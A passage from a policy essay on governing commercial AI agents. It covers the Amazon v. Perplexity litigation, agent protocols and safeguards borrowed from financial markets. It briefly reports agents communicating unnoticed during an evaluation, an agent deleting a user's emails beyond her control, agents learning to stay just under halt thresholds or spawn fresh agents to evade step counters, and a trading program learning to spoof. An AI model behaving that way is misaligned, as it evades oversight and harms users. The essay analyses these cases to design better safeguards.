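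On August 4 the federal appeals court for the western states cancelled it. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the law punishes a person or company that accesses a computer without permission, and that the Assistant is a tool, not a person. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, because the pages go to the user's browser first. The court held that, on these facts, it is the user who enters Amazon's site, with the Assistant's help.

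Perplexity had compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that a browser does not decide where to go next, while the Assistant follows directions from Perplexity's servers. The court acknowledged that no earlier case closely matched this one. It read the law narrowly, partly because Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers guilty of a crime for helping Perplexity get in. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* welcomes the result, which the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had jointly urged.

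The court did not decide whether Perplexity would be liable if the Assistant caused harm, or whether a company with more control over its agent would count as entering the site itself. It noted that Amazon could still regulate access through the terms its customers accept. On September 10 the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

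Amazon soon turned to those terms. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent broke the conditions they had agreed to. The next day Amazon filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity that relies more on contract law. It accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

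Amazon objects to Meta's AI assistant Muse over security and privacy as well as openness, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse uses those details from secure storage without being able to see them.

An American website can therefore still try to block an agent or enforce its terms, but the anti-hacking law is unlikely to help against one that works like the Assistant. Shops can recognise an agent that signs its requests, so they can easily refuse it. If many shops refuse such agents, developers have a reason to hide them, and the August ruling made hiding less risky. Hidden agents also make agent traffic hard to measure, since a website may count them as people.

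### Safeguards that exist and safeguards that do not

The protocols supply some of the safeguards that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2025. That paper has three aims, which are to attribute agents' actions to someone, to shape how agents deal with others, and to detect and undo harm. The main proposals compare with the four protocols as follows:

| Proposal | Purpose | What the four protocols offer |
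|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Tie an agent's actions to a responsible person or company | AP2 ties a purchase to a user's key; Web Bot Auth ties a web request to a company's key |
| Certification | Support claims about how an agent behaves | Signed A2A cards prove who issued a claim, but not that it is true |
| Agent channels | Keep agents' traffic apart from other traffic | MCP gives agents their own way in, but they can still use ordinary web pages |
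| Oversight layers | Let a person or program step in | AP2 lets a shop call the user back |
| Commitment devices | Make agents' promises binding | AP2 shops sign the cart they offer |
| Incident reporting | Collect reports of harmful behaviour | No common system |
| Rollbacks | Reverse an agent's actions | AP2 supplies evidence for a dispute but does not reverse the payment |

Attribution has advanced the most, perhaps because shops and banks need to know whom to charge. But a key is useful only if someone has reliably linked it to a person or a company. AP2 also lets a trusted agent provider sign for its users, and everyone else must then trust the provider's claim that the user agreed.

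There are fewer tools for detecting harm. In August 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated unnoticed during an OpenAI evaluation. Supervisors who watch only the official channels may therefore miss some communication between agents.

Someone would also have to recognise an incident before reporting it. A shop sees one strange order, and a wallet provider sees one disputed payment. If the same fault affected thousands of agents, each company might treat its own cases as isolated mistakes unless they all reported to the same place.

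Some of an agent's actions are easier to undo than others. A shop can take back a pair of shoes, and a customer who paid by card can dispute the charge with the bank. But a payment in digital currency is usually final unless the recipient agrees to return it, and nobody can take back private information once an agent has revealed it.

Reversals also need limits, because otherwise customers could blame the agent for any purchase they regretted and leave the shop with the cost. AP2's records would help to separate agent errors from regretted purchases by showing whether a purchase broke the user's conditions. They would be less help to the concertgoer whose agent listed the wrong seating blocks, because the tickets would match the signed mandate. The dispute would then be about whether the concertgoer should have noticed the error on the approval screen.

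## Which lessons from markets apply to agent infrastructure

Exchanges had to decide who could buy faster service, when to stop trading and who was responsible for a mistaken order. Companies that serve AI agents now face similar decisions, and several writers have looked to financial markets for guidance. In the podcast interview *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, begins with the flash crash and then describes a similar spiral in an online bookshop.

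Two sellers on Amazon were offering the same used book. Michael Eisen, who noticed the prices, worked out that one seller seemed to be setting its price about 1% below the other's, while the other set its price about 30% above the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by nearly 29% (0.99 × 1.3). With one round a day, a $20 book would pass $2 million after 46 days, and this book's price did get that high. Each rule made sense by itself, and people had plenty of time to step in, but it was nobody's job to watch the two prices together.

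In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) also use the flash crash as a warning, and worry that a crash among AI agents could spread to the rest of the economy. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* treats one agent booking the wrong flight as a smaller concern than millions of agents that each work as intended but together cause harm. These comparisons make such a failure plausible, but they do not show that a safeguard from an exchange would work on a website. That depends on whether the website has the features that made the safeguard work on the exchange.

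### Fast lanes and equal access

Exchanges sell space next to their computers and can give every customer who buys it the same length of cable. A marketplace for AI agents could likewise sell faster access to anyone on the same published terms, and measure whether customers on the same plan get equally fast replies.

This would matter most where responding faster wins customers. When models hired contractors in the simulated market that Bansal and colleagues built, GPT-4.1 spread its choices most evenly, but it still took the first offer 60% of the time and the third only 13.3%. A contractor who paid for a faster connection could win customers without doing better work.

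Exchanges have not settled the question of equal access. In September 2025, Investment Executive reported that the London Stock Exchange would open its roof to high-speed rivals and that the FCA was investigating a possible competition problem in access to data.

On the web, the connection may matter much less than the agent. Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users, and they expect assistants to bargain far more often than people do. If a better assistant saved a household 2% on $30,000 of yearly spending, the household would keep an extra $600. An equal connection would not help a neighbour with a worse assistant get the same saving. Staff would also find it much harder to measure how well an agent bargains than to measure a cable.

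### Interfaces that do what they claim

Direct Edge's Hide Not Slide orders did not work as its filed rules described. In agent infrastructure, too, somebody should compare an interface's published description with its actual behaviour. This is especially important for MCP tools, because a language model chooses a tool by reading its description and cannot see the code.

MCP has no built-in check that a tool's description matches its code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them and found a mismatch in 9.93%, or about 1,900 tools. Most of these descriptions misstated the tool's main function, often by claiming features that the code lacked. Others left out side effects. The researchers give the example of a weather tool that also saves the city a user asks about and sends it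 to an analytics service.

The researchers used a language model for the comparisons. Because a model's answer can depend on how a question is worded, they asked it once whether the description matched the code and once to look for mismatches, then used another prompt to settle disagreements. The 9.93% is therefore an estimate, but it is high enough to make checking worthwhile.

Checking tool descriptions would be harder than checking an exchange's rules, because an exchange has to file rule changes, while a tool's developer can change the code at any time without telling anyone. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), another study of MCP tools, notes that a single comparison of text and code cannot catch a description that later goes out of date. Shi and colleagues suggest that the registries where developers list their tools should verify descriptions before accepting them. Registries would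 also have to repeat the check after every update.

*Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) proposes that exchanges write their matching rules in mathematical form, so that anyone can work out what the rules allow. A computer could then prove, for example, that no order is ever filled before one with higher priority. The same method could work for a payment system's rule that no purchase exceeds $100. It would be little help with a tool advertised as finding "suitable" insurance, because nobody has defined the word precisely enough to test.

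### Batches in place of a race

Batch auctions would remove almost all the advantage of being a few microseconds faster in share trading. Similarly, a shopping agent on the web could wait five seconds and compare every offer that had arrived, and a ticket seller could collect requests for ten minutes before deciding who gets the seats.

Inverso and colleagues argue that training agents to behave well is not enough if the rules of the market reward something else. An agent that learns from results will learn to race if the first request always wins. They also point out a drawback of batching, which is that prices no longer adjust continuously.

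Ticket sales show a more serious difficulty with drawing lots, which can replace a race for speed with a race to send the most requests. Suppose 1,000 fans each send one request for 100 tickets and the seller draws lots, so each fan has a 10% chance. If a tout's agents add 9,000 requests under false names, the tout gets about 90 of the tickets and each fan's chance falls to 1%.

A batch auction for shares avoids this because every bid commits the bidder to pay. Tickets could also go to the highest bidders, but many fans would consider that unfair. Without bidding, the seller would need proof that each request came from a different person. Tomašev and colleagues discuss forms of proof that include an iris scan, which is a lot to ask of someone buying a concert ticket. Batching is easiest to justify when a buyer's agent does it alone, since the agent can compare offers without identifying anyone.

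### Spending limits outside the agent

Someone who notices that an agent has gone wrong still has to reach the controls. Meta's director of AI safety was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, when it began deleting her emails in bulk. According to Krebs on Security (2026), she wrote, "I couldn't stop it from my phone," and had to run to the computer.

Knight Capital had a limit that was not connected to any system that could block orders. A shopping agent's spending limit should be set in a system that can refuse payments, such as the user's wallet or bank, where the agent cannot change it.

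Suppose a company's fleet of agents malfunctions and makes 50 purchases a second at $20 each. It spends $1,000 a second. The result depends on what stops it:

| Safeguard | Time until the fleet stops | Purchases | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who reacts in ten minutes | 600 seconds | 30,000 | $600,000 |
| A $10,000 cap on the whole fleet | 10 seconds | 500 | $10,000 |
| The same cap, but counting only confirmed payments, which take 3 seconds to confirm | 13 seconds | 650 | $13,000 |
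| A $10,000 cap on each of 200 agents, plus the same person | 600 seconds | 30,000 | $600,000 |

The cap on the whole fleet reduces the loss by more than 98%, but how a cap is designed matters. In the third row, the fleet keeps buying while the wallet waits for confirmations. The SEC anticipated this problem when it refused to let brokers count only completed trades. In the last row, each agent's cap looks cautious, but the caps add up to $2 million. Each agent spends only $5 a second and would need more than half an hour to reach its cap, so the person stops the fleet before then.

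A cap also has to suit the business. If the fleet normally spends $5,000 a day, a daily cap of $10,000 will rarely interfere with its work. If it normally spends $5 million, the cap would have to be so high that a malfunction could do a lot of damage before reaching it.

The main weakness of this lesson is that many harmful actions involve no spending, such as deleting an inbox or publishing a customer's medical details. The blogger meelod, in *Useful Is Not Governable*, observes that a position limit has a clear meaning in trading, whereas the right limit for an AI agent depends on its job. Meelod suggests separating what an agent may propose, what it may prepare, what it may do with approval and what it may never do. For example, an agent that compares suppliers should not, by default, be able to sign a contract.

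Zittrain suggests a limit that does not depend on money. Each packet of data on the internet carries a counter, and if the packet passes through too many routers without arriving, a router discards it. An agent could similarly stop after a certain number of steps until a person restarts it. But an agent might keep its own count or start a second agent with a fresh one, so the services it uses would have to do the counting, as routers do for packets.

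### When many owners' agents act alike

Suppose 1,000 companies run identical fleets of agents, each fleet with a $10,000 spending cap, and a fake review leads every fleet to buy the same product. In ten seconds, the fleets make 500,000 purchases and spend $10 million. Every cap works correctly, and each company sees only its own $10,000 in spending.

Spending caps also don't help when agents stop buying. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested AI shoppers before and after Google replaced a preview version of its Gemini 2.5 Flash model with the official release. Products' shares of purchases changed substantially, and the model switched from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top. These were experimental purchases, but if many real customers used one model, a shop could lose much of its business overnight after an update, without any agent breaking a rule.

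*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes the events of August 2007, when one or more large investment funds had to sell their holdings quickly. The sales moved prices and caused losses at many other funds that held similar shares but had no formal connection to the sellers. In the paper's simulation, crowding into the same trade raised the risk that two agents would suffer losses together from 39.2% to 79.3%. The simulation used invented data, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but do not estimate how likely it is in a real market.

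*Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024), an essay on the legal website Lawfare, discusses a warning from Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, that a future crisis might come from many firms relying on one AI model or data source. The economist Tyler Cowen replies that the number of models will grow and that firms will profit from being different. This is reasonable, but having many models does not guarantee that firms will make different decisions. In 2007, separately managed funds had ended up with similar holdings.

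Frazier's essay also describes a proposal by the economist Albert Kyle to make traders state the maximum speed at which they will buy, which would spread their orders over the day. In the example of the 1,000 fleets, suppose each wallet released its $10,000 evenly over ten hours. After ten minutes the fleets would have spent about $167,000 instead of $10 million, and people would have time to notice. But nobody could make a large purchase quickly, so users would need a way to get an exception.

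A speed limit doesn't reveal when fleets of agents are acting together. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, has proposed that large institutions send regulators encrypted information about their activities, which software could combine without revealing whose it was. Payment companies could perhaps share data on surges in purchases the same way, if they agreed on who should receive it.

### Pauses across many services

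In 2010, when the NYSE went into slow mode, orders went to other exchanges instead. American markets now stop trading in shares, options and futures at the same time. The equivalent for agents would be a shared alarm, on which shops, wallets and tool providers would all refuse requests from the faulty agents.

Exchanges can halt trading because they agree on a trigger, such as a 7% fall in the S&P 500. Nobody has a comparable trigger for the web. A surge in purchases might come from a fault or from the first day of a sale, and a false alarm would shut down useful services. Whoever controlled the alarm could also use it against a competitor.

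Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do harm. A share order can usually wait 15 minutes, but an agent stopped after booking a flight and before finding a hotel leaves its user with only part of a trip booked. An agent that orders medicine may be unsafe to stop unless a person can take over.

Agents might also learn to avoid the trigger. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey of research, warns that learning programs could trade just below the level that sets off a halt, or exploit predictable price movements after one. Similarly, if shops blocked any agent that made 1,000 requests a minute, an agent might learn to make 999 requests a minute.

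A pause is more practical within one company's system. A card network could hold payments for one suspicious product while letting other purchases through. Meelod argues that the right mechanism depends on the system, and that limiting the rate of requests or reversing the agent's actions may work better than a pause.

### Records of failed attempts

Economists could not measure the speed race in London until they had the losing traders' messages. Agent services should therefore record refused payments and rejected requests as well as successful ones. If an agent guesses 200 discount codes and only the last one works, a record of completed sales shows the discount but omits the 199 failed guesses.

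An exchange receives all the attempts to trade on it and uses a single clock to put them in order. An agent can make one attempt at each of 40 shops, so no shop sees anything unusual. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* recommends ways to trace an agent's identity and actions across different systems over time. Tomašev and colleagues want tamper-proof records of everything agents do.

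A full record of agents' activity could reveal a great deal about their users, since a request to an agent may mention an illness or a divorce. A share order contains little more than a price and a quantity. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) considers identifiers, live monitoring and activity logs, and notes that some versions are more intrusive than others. Even the Consolidated Audit Trail, which covers only American shares and options, had problems with both cost and privacy.

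A safer design would let each company keep its own records but give each task a common reference number, so investigators could match the records after an incident. This would be slower than using a central record, and it would fail if companies deleted their records too soon.

### Who answers for an agent

Every order on an American exchange carries the identifier of a broker that is responsible for it. Zittrain proposes something similar for agents, a kind of licence plate, which lets the authorities but not other drivers find out who owns a car. To encourage people to label their agents, the law could limit how much they owe if a labelled agent causes harm.

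The payment limit would make labels more attractive but give owners less reason to spend money preventing harm. Trading firms with little capital already have this weak incentive, and the law would deliberately create it for owners too. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring insurance above the limit, if insurers were willing to sell it.

Tomašev and colleagues mention the stricter option of making it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. Licensing works on exchanges partly because a firm has to go through a member to trade there. But anyone with a computer can run an open-source agent, perhaps from another country, and most websites accept requests from strangers, so a ban would be hard to enforce and would mainly affect people who obey it.

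A licence plate would also leave open some questions raised in Tech Policy Press: what an agent's owner authorised it to do, for how long, and whether the owner can withdraw the permission. Payment mandates partly answer these questions for purchases. Participants in a workshop that Zittrain helped organise at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center were still asking whether agents should have plates at all and how anonymous they should be.

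Companies can be held responsible for their AI systems even where no licence is required. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a case in which a tribunal found Air Canada liable for its chatbot, which needed no licence. That works when a customer knows which company to sue. Even when a firm is licensed, it can be unclear who is responsible. Brokers have recently begun connecting customers' AI agents to trading accounts, and Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* reports that it remains unclear who pays when an agent goes wrong.

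### What exchanges have that the open web lacks

Many of these difficulties come from a few differences between exchanges and the open web:

| | Exchange | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Members, and customers who trade through them | Almost anyone |
| Order of events | One matching engine ranks all orders for a share on that exchange | Every service has its own queue and clock |
| Measure of harm | Mostly prices and money | Also privacy, health, reputation and time |
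| Closing hours | Usually a daily break | None |
| Power to undo | The exchange can cancel trades | Each company decides for itself |

The power to undo mistakes is especially valuable. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled trades covering 5.5 million shares, according to IT Brew (2025). No one has similar authority over a chain of actions in which an agent reads an email, hires a contractor and pays a deposit. Closing hours also help, because a firm can repair its software before the next day's trading. Overnight trading in American shares will reduce this advantage.

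*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides agent systems by who can make the rules. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may share a platform with agreed rules, or the agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The further a system is from having a single owner, the fewer controls a company that runs an agent can apply by itself.

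An exchange is a shared platform with agreed rules, so its lessons should apply best to similar platforms, such as a card network or a large online marketplace, which can admit members, refuse requests and reverse some payments. The lessons apply much less to agents that meet on unrelated websites. Hard limits are an exception, because an agent's wallet can enforce them on any website.

Meelod adds that AI agents are harder to understand than most trading programs and may change after approval. It still presents finance as a useful source of questions, such as who owns each limit and what happens to actions already under way when somebody stops the agent.

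Market rules may not be the best ones to copy. In *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*, Azzutti (2025) finds that financial regulation has consistently lagged behind trading technology. Azzutti also compares MiFID II's main provision on algorithmic trading with the EU's AI Act, and concludes that the AI Act has more detailed requirements for human oversight, risk management and documentation. More detailed rules don't necessarily work better, but they give lawmakers an alternative to copying market rules.

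CME's pause in E-mini trading during the flash crash was automatic, although Frazier credits "human intervention" with the recovery. Accounts like Frazier's could lead readers to rely on people to step in during an agent crash, even though people are the slowest part of the system.

### Layers of supervision and the fear of gatekeepers

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose using software to supervise financial AI at four levels. Checks running alongside each model could block an action within milliseconds. Each firm's software would look for patterns across all its models, and the regulator's software would look for patterns across firms, using data that does not identify the firms. Independent auditors would run their own checks.

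Their example is spoofing. In earlier simulations, a program told only to maximise profit learned to spoof, and extra training to discourage spoofing made it much less common. Under the proposal, a detector beside the program would check for spoofing by that program, the firm's software for spoofing split among several programs, and the regulator's software for spoofing across several firms. A view across firms like this was missing in the example of the 1,000 fleets. But Kurshan and colleagues assembled the design from separate experiments, which cannot show how well the four levels would work together.

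Tomašev and colleagues also want machines to do most of the monitoring. AI overseers would flag suspicious activity, other automated systems could freeze an account while they gathered evidence, and people would review only the hardest cases. This would focus people's attention where it was most useful, but they would never see anything the AI overseers failed to flag. The NYSE's surveillance software had the same weakness when it ignored specialists' trades below an outdated threshold.

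The more effective such a system is, the more power it gives to whoever runs it. Kurshan and colleagues warn that a central layer of regulation would be a single point of failure, so they would spread supervision among organisations with differently designed software. Zittrain has an older and broader concern about losing the freedom to put something new online without first getting accredited by a government or a company. The internet grew because of that freedom, and Zittrain considers it valuable despite the security problems it caused. A licensing body for agents could take it away, and so could a few large companies that decided which agents to admit. Amazon already uses some of this power. It has fought Perplexity's shopping agent in court since 2025, and in September 2026 it also began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant.

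AI Frontiers suggests a way to identify agents without a new law or government body. An agent would carry a profile linked to the person or company behind it. A neutral third party would hold the private details and release them only through a legal process if the agent caused harm. Several such organisations could compete, so there would be no single licensing office. But if the largest shops accepted profiles from only one or two of them, those few would still become gatekeepers.
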